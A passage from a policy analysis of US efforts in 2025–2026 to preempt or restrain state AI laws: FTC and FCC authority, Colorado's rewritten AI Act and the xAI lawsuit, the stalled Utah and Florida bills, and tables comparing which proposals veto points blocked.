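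The FCC's 90-day deadline starts when the Commerce Department identifies the onerous state laws, which it has not yet done. An even larger problem is that the FCC may lack the authority to preempt them. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency has no power to preempt state law "unless and until Congress confers power upon it", and Congress has given the FCC power over communication by wire and radio. Chatbots reach their users over the internet, but so do banks, and that does not let the FCC write rules for banks' financial statements. Since 2024, judges have also had to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading.

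The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader authority. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices in most industries. The order gave the commission until March 11 to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models". The commission voted 2–0 to publish a proposal and released it on July 1, almost four months late.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that consumers generally expect an AI system to aim for accuracy. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal may therefore be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The commission used Colorado's law as its example, and the FTC (2026) said in the announcement that federal law implicitly preempts such a law wherever the two conflict.

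*FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, by the law firm Steptoe, calls the theory behind the FTC's proposal significant and new. Deception cases usually concern what a company tells customers about its product, and the proposal would extend them to how the company designs and optimizes a model. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) adds that Colorado had already revised its law when the commission criticized it.

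The theory depends on a company being unable to obey both state and federal law, but the commission accepts in its proposal that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by truthfully disclosing its model's aims, subject to certain conditions. If a company can follow Colorado's law and tell its users that it does, it can obey both.

Critics raised wider objections before comments closed on July 31. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that obeying a law that protects consumers is not deceptive and that the commission had not shown how it could be. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and its allies wrote that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making a federal agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. They argued that the disclaimers make this worse because they are another form of compelled speech. They also warned that the proposal was so vague that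 officials could use it to pressure developers informally. Both groups argued that the commission has no authority to preempt state AI laws.

An FTC policy statement probably cannot preempt state AI laws by itself. A policy statement explains how an agency intends to use its powers but does not have the force of law. In 2009 the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's announcement that its approval of drug labels preempted patients' lawsuits under state law. The FTC could seek more authority for its view by writing a binding rule, but Congress has made that process slow. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) quotes the executive order's instruction that the statement "must explain" when federal law preempts certain state AI laws, which suggests that the commission received its conclusion before it began its analysis.

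A company could still cite the statement in its own lawsuit against a state, and the FTC could bring a deception case against a company that complied with a state law. The commission does not seem to have adopted a final version of the statement by early December.

The FTC's statement hardly affects the frontier laws, because they do not regulate what models tell their users. It might affect a stricter law, such as one requiring models to refuse questions about how to make a dangerous virus, because developers would have to withhold answers that might be true. Few consumers would feel deceived by such a refusal, but a company could cite the broad phrase "truthful outputs" to argue against the law.

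### The request for a bill and its exceptions

The order also directed two White House advisers to recommend a law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, which led to the March 2026 recommendations. They could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The advisers could add other exceptions, but the order does not list laws on catastrophic risk as one.

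These exceptions limit only the recommendation to Congress. The task force can still sue over a child safety law, and the Commerce Department can still call one onerous. The White House said it would leave laws on fraud, consumer protection and children alone, but the sections on lawsuits and grants don't include that promise.

### The administration's case and the states' response

The administration justifies acting alone by arguing that AI is moving too quickly to wait for Congress. The order describes a race with foreign adversaries that American companies can win only if they are free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation". Fifty different sets of rules would be hardest on startups, which cannot afford lawyers in every state.

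This worry is reasonable for laws like Colorado's, which apply to many ordinary businesses, but less convincing for the three frontier laws, which exempt smaller companies from their main duties and do not require a model to express a view. The order omits the strongest reason for federal control, which is federal expertise in weapons and cyberattacks.

Critics in both parties, as well as civil liberties and consumer groups, feared that the order would favor the largest AI companies, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026), an Associated Press story. The order offers no federal safety rules to replace the state rules it targets, which was also the main complaint about the moratorium. Its defenders can answer that it doesn't remove any state law by itself, and that Trump asked Congress for a replacement in it.

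By mid-June the White House had not indicated that it had sued any state or withheld money, as it had threatened to do. State legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. Edly-Allen, whose audit bill was then awaiting Pritzker's decision, told the Associated Press that Illinois is "pretty independent."

The number of bills is imperfect evidence of the order's effect, because the order may have led legislators to write milder bills. The Associated Press found that states had moved from broad bills to more targeted ones, but it attributed the change partly to governors' vetoes, which came before the order. Direct pressure on legislators, such as a White House memo against a Utah bill, may also have had effects that a national count would miss.

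### Using executive power on developers

Presidents can also act on AI developers without Congress, and they have more legal authority to do that than to act against state laws. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial readiness, to require companies to report their safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Wiener used the same threshold in SB 1047 a few months later. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

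Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models set up a voluntary framework for federal testing of new models before their release. Any developer could refuse to take part, and a later president could cancel the framework. But it was quick to create and gave companies nothing to challenge in court.

The export controls that cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that month were compulsory. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute in this field, lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad. Releasing the technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Violators can go to prison. Congress exempted decisions under the act from the usual requirement to ask for public comment and from most ordinary court review, so a company has far fewer ways to delay an export control than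 a state has to delay a grant condition.

Even so, the legal basis for such a control is open to dispute. People who use a model over the internet receive its answers, not its weights, and the Commerce Department had long held that giving a customer access to cloud computing is not in itself an export. A developer could argue that the department had gone beyond what Congress allowed, but would have to do so while the control was in force and while depending on the department for other licenses.

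Congress gave the president broad power over exports decades ago and has kept renewing it, so in June one department could restrict a leading developer within weeks of deciding there was a problem. But Congress has never given him power over state AI laws, and a year after he signed Executive Order 14365, no court had struck down a frontier AI law and no state was known to have lost a grant over one.

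Since June the administration has mostly returned to cooperating with AI companies. On September 29, 2026, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*), and Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In November the Justice Department, which already has a task force to challenge state AI laws, set up a second one to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

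## How lawsuits and White House pressure changed state bills in Colorado, Utah and Florida

No federal statute preempted state AI laws in 2026, but in the first five months of the year Colorado replaced its AI discrimination law before it took effect, and House leaders in Utah and Florida kept AI bills from a floor vote. The Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against Colorado, the White House had told Utah legislators that it opposed their bill, and Florida's House speaker said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. It is unclear which of these outcomes would have happened without federal pressure.

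### Colorado's 2024 law

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. That made Colorado the first state with comprehensive AI regulations, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The law covered "high-risk" systems of any size, such as software that helps decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a university place, and had little to do with frontier models. HB 2094, the Virginia bill that Youngkin vetoed in 2025, also covered high-risk systems of any size.

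Developers of these systems, and the businesses using them ("deployers"), had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. KUNC's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado AI* (2026), a public radio report, describes algorithmic discrimination as a computer system producing biased results that disadvantage certain people. The bias can be unintentional. Suppose a company trains hiring software on the records of its past employees, most of whom are men. The software may learn to prefer details that are more common on men's résumés, even if it never sees an applicant's sex. Companies were expected to look for such patterns and act on them.

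Many people in the technology industry warned that the law would make companies avoid Colorado, according to *Colorado Act Legislation*, a note by the law firm Taft. Polis spent two years urging legislators to revise the law he had signed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). In August 2025 legislators could not agree on a rewrite, so they postponed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

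### The equal protection argument

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court on April 9, 2026. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, a case summary with the court's docket, lists six constitutional claims, which concern free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The company argued that the law would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. Musk had supported SB 1047 in 2024, so the lawsuit does not mean that he opposes every state AI law.

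The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law. The department challenged two parts of the law under the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which requires a state to have a very strong reason to treat people differently because of their race.

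Its broader argument was about the duty to prevent unintended discrimination, which required a deployer to monitor its system's results and correct any unlawful difference between groups. The department argued that almost any system will produce some differences, and that a business worried about liability will adjust its system until they disappear, which requires paying attention to race and sex. In the department's view, the state would then be pushing private companies to make the kind of racial distinctions that it could not make itself.

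The main legal question is whether a duty to look for unequal results amounts to a duty to take race into account. Colorado could reply that a company can often fix a biased system by dropping a criterion that predicts nothing useful, without sorting anyone by race. Federal employment law has also held employers liable for "disparate impact" since 1971, meaning that a rule is neutral on paper but works against one group, and the employer can't justify it. If Colorado's duty is unconstitutional, much of federal civil rights law is in doubt as well. Justice Antonin Scalia raised that possibility in 2009, so the argument is serious, but the Supreme Court has never adopted it.

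The department also challenged the law's exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Colorado was more vulnerable on this point, especially after the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023, because the state was forbidding some racial preferences and permitting others. It could still answer that the exemption did not require any company to favor anyone. No judge has ruled on either argument.

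In its announcement the Justice Department (2026) also complained that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results", which was Trump's objection in the December executive order. But an equal protection claim had a procedural advantage, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government an unconditional right to join such a case if the attorney general certifies that it is important to the public. The judge granted the department's request on that basis the day it arrived. None of the three frontier laws involves race or sex, so the government could not use this route against them.

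### The agreement not to enforce

The parties then asked the court to pause the case, and a magistrate judge agreed on April 27. The order bars Weiser from enforcing the 2024 law, or investigating violations of it, until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any replacement that legislators passed in the same session, although nobody had yet introduced one. xAI does not have to file its request until 28 days after the state finishes writing its rules.

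The magistrate judge based the order on the parties' agreement and the money they would save by waiting, and did not consider whether the law was constitutional. Weiser may not have given up much, since he expected the legislature to change the law, and he confirmed that he would not enforce the old one that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

The pause could matter more for the new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general must adopt the rules by then. If he does so on the last day, xAI will have until January 29 to file, and the court may take months to decide. The order protects companies from enforcement over any violation that occurs before the pause ends, so the state could not later bring a case against a business that ignored the law during those months. The new law also gives consumers no right to sue.

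By mid-November xAI had not filed its request. The only docket entry since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal from the case.

### What replaced the 2024 law

Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14. The signed text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), repeals and replaces the 2024 law's provisions, so that law never took effect.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
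| Coverage | High-risk AI systems | Automated tools that use personal data and materially influence an important decision |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None; existing discrimination law applies |
| Checks for bias | Regular impact assessments by deployers | None |
| Exemption for diversity programs | Yes | None |
| Notice to consumers | Before a decision and after an unfavorable one | Before a decision, and within 30 days after an unfavorable one |
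| Human review of an unfavorable decision | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation until 2030 |
| Start | February 1, then June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Under the new law, a developer must tell its business customers what the tool is for, what kinds of data it learned from, and when not to use it. A rejected job applicant or borrower can find out what part the tool played and ask for wrong information to be corrected. These rights help a person who knows that something went wrong, but they do less about a pattern of discrimination, because one rejected applicant can't see how the tool treated thousands of others and the company no longer has to check. EPIC, the privacy group that later opposed the FTC's proposal, complained that the rewrite removed many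 important safety and testing requirements.

The new law also excludes chatbots that answer questions or generate content if their terms of use forbid using them for these decisions and nobody sells or configures them for that purpose. xAI could probably keep Grok outside the law by including such a ban in its terms. That would make it harder for xAI to show that the law harms it, which it must do to continue its lawsuit.

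### Why Colorado retreated

The dates suggest that the lawsuit alarmed the legislature. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill's official history, shows that sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, a week after the Justice Department joined the case. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis had signed it within two weeks. The bill omitted the diversity exemption that the department had challenged.

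But most of the work came earlier. A task force that Polis convened had spent six months on a new framework, according to Colorado House Democrats, and the bill adopted many of its recommendations. The task force must therefore have started around November 2025, before Trump signed his executive order and about five months before xAI sued. The missing exemption is also weak evidence, because it was an exception to the duty to prevent discrimination and had no purpose once legislators removed that duty.

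The bill also gathered an unlikely group of supporters in a week. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026), the record of its first hearing, lists supporters including the state's technology association, the ACLU, a disability rights coalition, the hospital association and the teachers' union. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Reports both wanted amendments, and the record lists no witness as opposed. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law, told CBS News (2026) that the law had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps a little ahead of his time.

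The lawsuit may have made agreement easier. Polis and many of the same companies had asked for a rewrite in 2025 and got only a delay. A year later, legislators also had a detailed proposal, a June start date and a federal lawsuit, and nobody can separate the effects of these with certainty. Still, the April order had made the June date much less urgent and could have given legislators an excuse to wait. They passed the bill anyway, which suggests that they wanted the change for their own reasons. Pressure from Polis and business explains the retreat better than the lawsuit does, and the lawsuit's clearest effect is the pause in enforcement.

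### Utah's frontier bill

Utah's HB 286 was much closer to SB 53 than to Colorado's law. Doug Fiefia, the Republican and former Google employee who had criticized the federal moratorium in 2025, sponsored it. The version that reached the House floor, Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have applied its main duties to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue that had trained a model using at least 10^26 operations.

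These developers would have had to publish and follow a "public safety plan", the bill's name for a safety framework, and publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. They would have had to report safety incidents to the state's AI office within 15 days, or to the police or another safety agency within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Every three months, they would have had to send the office a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The bill protected whistleblowers but did not require an independent audit. It allowed fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

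HB 286 was stricter than New York's law in one respect, because it would have required developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if no one had been hurt.

Fiefia also added duties to protect children. A large frontier developer would have needed a separate child protection plan if its chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. Fiefia told legislators about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT and whose family is suing OpenAI. The child protection duties gave the bill a popular purpose in a conservative state, and meant that a federal attack on its frontier rules would also threaten its protections for children.

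### How the bill ended

A House committee recommended the bill by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent, according to its report to the speaker (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a copy of the legislature's list of actions, shows that the bill never left the House, although PYMNTS, a payments news site, wrote that it died in the state Senate.

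| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 20 | House introduces HB 286 |
| January 27 | Committee recommends it, 8–0 |
| Early February | White House officials urge Fiefia to drop it |
| February 5 | House "circles" it during floor debate |
| February 12 | White House sends its memo |
| March 3 | House returns it to the Rules Committee |
| March 6 | House strikes its enacting clause and files it with bills not passed |

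House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to circle HB 286, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. Circling a bill in Utah sets it aside on the floor calendar until a member moves to bring it back, and nobody did. Striking the enacting clause, the opening formula that gives a bill legal force, formally ended HB 286 near the end of the session, weeks after the decision not to vote on it.

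White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo from the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, says the administration is "categorically opposed" to the bill and considers it "unfixable". It gives no legal argument and proposes no changes. Officials had been no more specific in private, according to a source in Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill*, who said nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy them. The memo went to the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, which may be how the story about the Senate started.

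The legislature's dates show that the memo came a week after the House circled the bill, so it cannot have caused the first delay. UPR, a Utah public radio station, incorrectly put the memo a few days before. Private pressure might have caused that delay, since Axios reported in mid-February that White House officials had been talking to Fiefia for two weeks, but nobody has shown that Snider knew about those conversations when he made his motion.

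The memo probably helped make the delay permanent. House Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters he could understand some of the administration's concerns, particularly about states writing rules that touch on national security (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). Melissa McKay, a child safety advocate in Utah, said the memo had created enough confusion to doom the bill.

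State leaders also had their own objections. Schultz told the Deseret News that HB 286 "went well beyond protecting kids" and that legislators needed more time. Cullimore, who had sponsored most of Utah's earlier AI laws, said the bill regulated a general technology instead of a particular use of it. Newsom had used a version of that argument against SB 1047. Cullimore's record makes it plausible that he would have opposed the bill without prompting from Washington.

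The same leaders supported another of Fiefia's bills, HB 438, which would have stopped chatbots that imitate friends or romantic partners from encouraging minors to harm themselves. It had passed the House and a Senate committee by early March. Legislators were willing to regulate AI companies that session, but they resisted the requirement in Fiefia's other bill that developers publish plans for catastrophic risks. That requirement was also the part of the bill closest to SB 53, which David Sacks had criticized as adding to a patchwork of state rules.

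Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, publicly disagreed with the White House. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that he said "regulation should be left to the states" and that the Supreme Court would support him if he acted against companies selling sexualized chatbots to children. He seemed to consider developing a model to compete with China a different matter, so his comments defended the bill's rules on children strongly but its rules on frontier models much less so. The House did not send HB 286 to Cox, so he never had to say whether he would sign it.

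### Florida's speaker and the governor's bill

Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had asked for an AI Bill of Rights and was its main supporter. The bill was a set of consumer protections that included rules on children's use of chatbots. The state Senate passed it in early March 2026. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* reports that Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the House, then told reporters that he would not take it up and that he agreed with the White House about state AI laws.

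DeSantis could do little about this, because a veto doesn't help a governor pass a bill. A governor can call legislators into a special session but can't make a chamber vote.

The evidence of federal influence is weaker in Florida than in Utah. No White House memo about the Florida bill has become public, and Perez may have reached his view independently. He and DeSantis had fought over immigration and the state budget in 2025, so he had other reasons to deny the governor a victory. Agreeing with a popular Republican president was a reason he could safely give in public.

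### A veto point that leaves little record

A governor who vetoes a bill must normally explain why. Newsom's message on SB 1047 gave Wiener objections to answer and critics a text to examine, and legislators could have overridden the veto. By contrast, the official record of HB 286's last appearance on the floor shows only the word "circled" and no votes. The public knows Schultz's and Perez's reasons only because reporters asked them.

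A leader who declines to schedule a vote also protects other members. Some Utah representatives may have liked HB 286 but feared offending the White House, while others may have disliked it but feared offending parents. A January poll obtained by the Deseret News found that more than 90 percent of Utah voters supported each part of the bill. Without a floor vote, no representative had to choose between the White House and parents. Members can usually try to force a bill onto the floor, but they would be defying the person who schedules votes on their own bills.

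This makes legislative leaders an efficient target for federal officials. Lawsuits and grant conditions need a legal basis, which a judge may reject. The White House needed none to write to Cullimore, and Utah could not challenge the memo in court because it gave no orders. But the method works only where leaders care what the president thinks, and the three states with frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, all have Democratic governors and legislatures.

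In early March, 50 Republican legislators from various states wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing Utah and other states to abandon AI safety bills. They argued that state action was consistent with conservative principles and with Trump's goals. One signer, Thad Claggett of Ohio, was revising a bill that would deny AI systems legal personhood, and told Axios that he would contact the White House once it was ready.

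The letter doesn't seem to have changed anything. It arrived the week HB 286 died, and the White House did not answer Axios' questions about it. The Republican governors who opposed the moratorium in 2025 could lobby their own states' senators, who each had a vote on the bill. The 50 legislators were appealing to the president, who did not need anyone's vote to keep up the pressure. Axios reported that fear of angering the White House was discouraging Republican legislators in several states, but there is no way to count the bills they decided not to write.

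### No known federal suit over the frontier laws

In March, Axios thought the frontier laws of California and New York, along with Colorado's law, were the most likely first targets. There seems to have been no federal lawsuit against the frontier law of California, New York or Illinois by the end of November. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a November 29 Broadband Breakfast article on a year of preemption efforts, mentions no lawsuits against state AI laws except those over Colorado's.

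A more important difference than the laws' start dates is that a company had already sued in Colorado, on a ground that entitled the government to join. No leading developer is known to have sued over the three frontier laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the strictest of them. The Justice Department could still sue on its own, but it would have to rely on the weaker claims about interstate commerce and compelled speech. The start dates don't explain the difference in treatment. New York's and Illinois's main duties begin only in 2027, but Colorado's law was not in force either when xAI sued, and SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

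## Comparing the episodes: which proposals were blocked, weakened or passed

Three states had enacted frontier AI laws by early December 2026, and Congress had enacted none. Some of the dozen proposals were meant to put new duties on AI developers, and others to remove duties or stop states from enforcing them.

| Proposal | Aim | Deciding stage | Outcome | Law that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
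| California SB 1047 (2024) | Restrain developers | Governor, after committees had cut the bill | Blocked | No frontier law until SB 53 |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Restrain developers | Governor | Blocked | Existing Virginia law |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Restrain developers | None stopped it | Passed | SB 53, in force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025–26) | Restrain developers | Governor | Weakened | The rewritten Act, from January 2027 |
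| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Restrain developers | None stopped it | Passed | SB 315, from January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Restrain developers | House leaders | Blocked | No frontier law |
| Florida AI Bill of Rights (2026) | Restrain developers | House speaker | Blocked | Existing Florida law |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Remove restraints | None stopped it | Passed | The milder law, from January 2027 |
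| Moratorium (2025) | Remove restraints | Senate floor | Blocked | State AI laws |
| Defense bill clause (2025) | Remove restraints | Congressional leaders and negotiators | Blocked | State AI laws |
| Executive Order 14365 (2025) | Remove restraints | Agencies and courts | Signed, but no frontier law displaced | State AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Both | House committee | Pending until January 3, 2027 | State AI laws |

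Each proposal has one row in the table, however many versions it went through. "Blocked" means it did not become law in the session when it was proposed. "Weakened" means it became law but lost a main duty after the legislature passed it. Anything else that became law is "passed". The executive order has no code because it needed no vote, and the FRONTIER Act has none because its session has not ended. The table leaves out bills still pending in other states. It includes the defense bill clause, although that never had a public text, because Republican leaders openly sought it and then gave up.

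### How the rules change the count

By these rules, veto points blocked four of the seven proposals to restrain developers and two of the three to remove restraints. Other reasonable rules give other results:

| Counting rule | Restraints blocked | Removals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The rules above | 4 of 7 | 2 of 3 |
| A weakened bill counts as blocked | 5 of 7 | 2 of 3 |
| Only proposals that would have set or overridden frontier rules | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
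| Only those proposals, and a weakened bill counts as blocked | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The FRONTIER Act counts as blocked in both columns | 5 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| The defense bill clause does not count | 4 of 7 | 1 of 2 |

Restraints did worse than removals under two of the six rules and better under the other four. With so few cases, one bill can reverse the comparison. Colorado could also move to the other column, because its 2024 law never took effect and could be treated as a restraint that the legislature weakened in 2026.

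The pattern is clearer by duty than by bill. Five of the bills would have required developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and three of those became law. Four required an outside check in at least one version, but only Illinois kept that requirement. Two would have banned the release of dangerous models, and neither ban became law.

The episodes are few, and they are not independent. MultiState describes safety bills of this kind as only a handful each session among thousands of AI bills. Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York and Illinois then borrowed from SB 53, so the three laws may be closer to one success that other states copied than to three separate successes.

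Most bills fail, so a list of failed bills proves little by itself. Political scientists who measure gridlock avoid this problem by counting issues instead of bills. Sarah Binder's method is to list the main issues of a congressional session, find the bills on each, and check whether any became law. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) extends her measure to the Congresses of 2013 to 2024. By that standard, the current Congress has so far failed once on frontier AI, regardless of how many bills its members drafted.

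### Building a model needs no vote

Critics of gridlock argue that it helps whoever gains from inaction. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues in a discussion of income inequality that gridlock "is not neutral" and that the United States has more veto players than nearly any other advanced democracy. The argument applies at least as well to AI, because a developer can train a larger model without asking any legislature, while a bill to restrict that training has to pass every stage of the legislative process.

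Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, explain why blocking legislation matters more in a field that changes quickly. Policy drift happens when a law's effects change because the world changes and the law doesn't. They argue that American institutions make blocking an update far easier than passing one, and that blocking attracts less attention. On this view, legislative inaction does not really preserve the status quo. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, no model had the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Congress had still passed no frontier law when Mythos appeared in 2026, so a much more dangerous system was subject to the same lack of federal rules.

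Delay also affects the two sides differently. Supporters of a failed preemption bill can try again next year, after paying for some extra compliance in the meantime. But if a bill restraining developers fails, a developer may release a model that nobody can recall, especially if it publishes the weights.

Drift can also affect laws that pass. *Political Veto Points and the Politics of Drift* (Farrell 2010), a commentary on related work by Hacker and Paul Pierson, notes that veto points cause trouble for existing laws as well as new bills. SB 53 is exposed to this because only the legislature can change its threshold of 10^26 operations. The law will cover too little if small models become dangerous, and it may cover too much if ordinary models grow past the threshold.

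Presidents can restrain developers without a vote, as the June 2026 export controls showed, but no veto point then protects the restraint from being removed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the loss of Biden's 2023 reporting requirement after the change of president as an example of how elections disrupt safety policy. A statutory requirement would have been harder to remove, because Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it.

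In theory, veto power could instead restrain developers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips that would run only under an agreed set of rules and fall back to stricter ones if the parties did not renew the agreement. If renewal required every party's consent, any one of them could block further development, and inaction would hurt developers. The paper concedes that major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

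The weakness of this argument is the assumption that developers were content with existing law. In 2025 many of them wanted new law. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked for a federal law preempting state restrictions on model development. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, suggested a moratorium on state frontier legislation until national standards existed. Both proposals required Congress to act, and it did not. Veto points therefore help developers only while existing law suits them, and California's law suited them less after SB 53.

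### How the same rules protect the states

In *The Procedural Safeguards of Federalism*, Clark (2008) argues that the Constitution protects states by making federal law hard to adopt. The Supremacy Clause gives priority only to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and none of these can be adopted without the Senate or the states. The smaller states insisted on equal votes in the Senate partly so they could block federal law or demand a compromise in return for their votes.

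This fits the AI record, since Trump's order could not override state laws by itself and governors fought the moratorium through their states' senators.

Opponents of state regulation describe the same protection as a problem. The R Street Institute's *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor* complains that gridlock in Congress lets California's legislature set the pace of American AI, "checked only sometimes by the governor's veto pen". The institute wants Congress to pass a light federal framework that preempts most state rules.

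Clark concedes in a footnote that, strictly speaking, these procedures protect the status quo, because they constrain the repeal of federal law as well as its adoption. Democratic Senators Brian Schatz and Chris Murphy face this problem with the GUARDRAILS Act, which they introduced to repeal Trump's order, according to Murphy's office. Their bill must pass both chambers and get past Trump's veto, so the same procedures that stop the order from becoming supreme law also help keep it in place.

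Veto points stopped preemption proposals and also pushed their supporters to make concessions. While Republican leaders were trying to use the 2025 defense bill, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* predicted that any new moratorium would need substantive federal policy attached to have a realistic chance. The 2026 drafts did include such policy, and Obernolte and Trahan also narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of comments, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

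The Constitution's lawmaking procedures protect states only from formal federal law, and put no limit on memos like the one the White House sent to Utah. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) points out that the executive order could not prevent states from legislating, but that its threat of lawsuits and lost funding was meant to discourage them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order anyway.

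From January 2027 the president's veto may matter more than the Senate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute writes that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation, but that any law must survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. Londono welcomes this as a chance for modest rules. The new Congress is also unlikely to pass the federal ceiling on state rules that developers want, so each side may be able to block the other's bills.

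### What large developers would accept

CSIS explains the outcomes more by how much a bill demanded than by which side wanted a new law. It found that the state bills with the heaviest duties failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. It calls the process "coevolution" because the same few companies, academics and advocacy groups took part in each debate, and the bills grew more alike as they lost their most disputed provisions. The clearest example is the duty to be able to shut a model down, which was in SB 1047 but which CSIS found in none of the newer state bills.

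But "industry practice" can mean what companies write or what they do. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. It also cites the nonprofit SaferAI, which rated every company's risk management weak or very weak and gave the best a score of 34 percent. A law that makes a company follow its own published framework could therefore require more than the company was already doing.

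Mythos poses the opposite problem for the CSIS account, because legislators left out something that a leading developer had shown it was willing to do. Anthropic chose not to release the model publicly and gave access only to vetted organizations. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled this decision and that another company might have decided differently. None of the three state laws requires such restraint, and New York removed a rule that would have. Developers may accept a practice while opposing a legal duty to follow it, and their willingness to accept the duty seems to be the better predictor of what passed.

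Even that version can become circular. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and backed SB 315, but if endorsing a bill that already seems likely to pass counts as acceptance, almost any law will fit the theory. A fair test would use positions that developers took before a bill seemed likely to pass. Illinois is the hardest case for the theory, because trade groups opposed the audits and similar requirements had failed in California and New York, which fit the theory better.

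The surviving duties were not trivial. Bloomberg Government argues that a narrow law can still be demanding, because the RAISE Act's 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines will force companies to detect and escalate incidents much faster.

Much of the filtering of proposals probably happened before any committee or governor acted. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the few states debating rules on AI developers were mostly considering transparency, not substantive requirements. Sponsors who expect a veto tend to write bills that will avoid one, and the official history of those bills doesn't show that the prospect of a veto shaped them.

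### Would the votes have gone the same way?

A veto point matters only if it stops a proposal that would otherwise have passed. One test for the six blocked proposals is whether a majority in each chamber was on record in favor.

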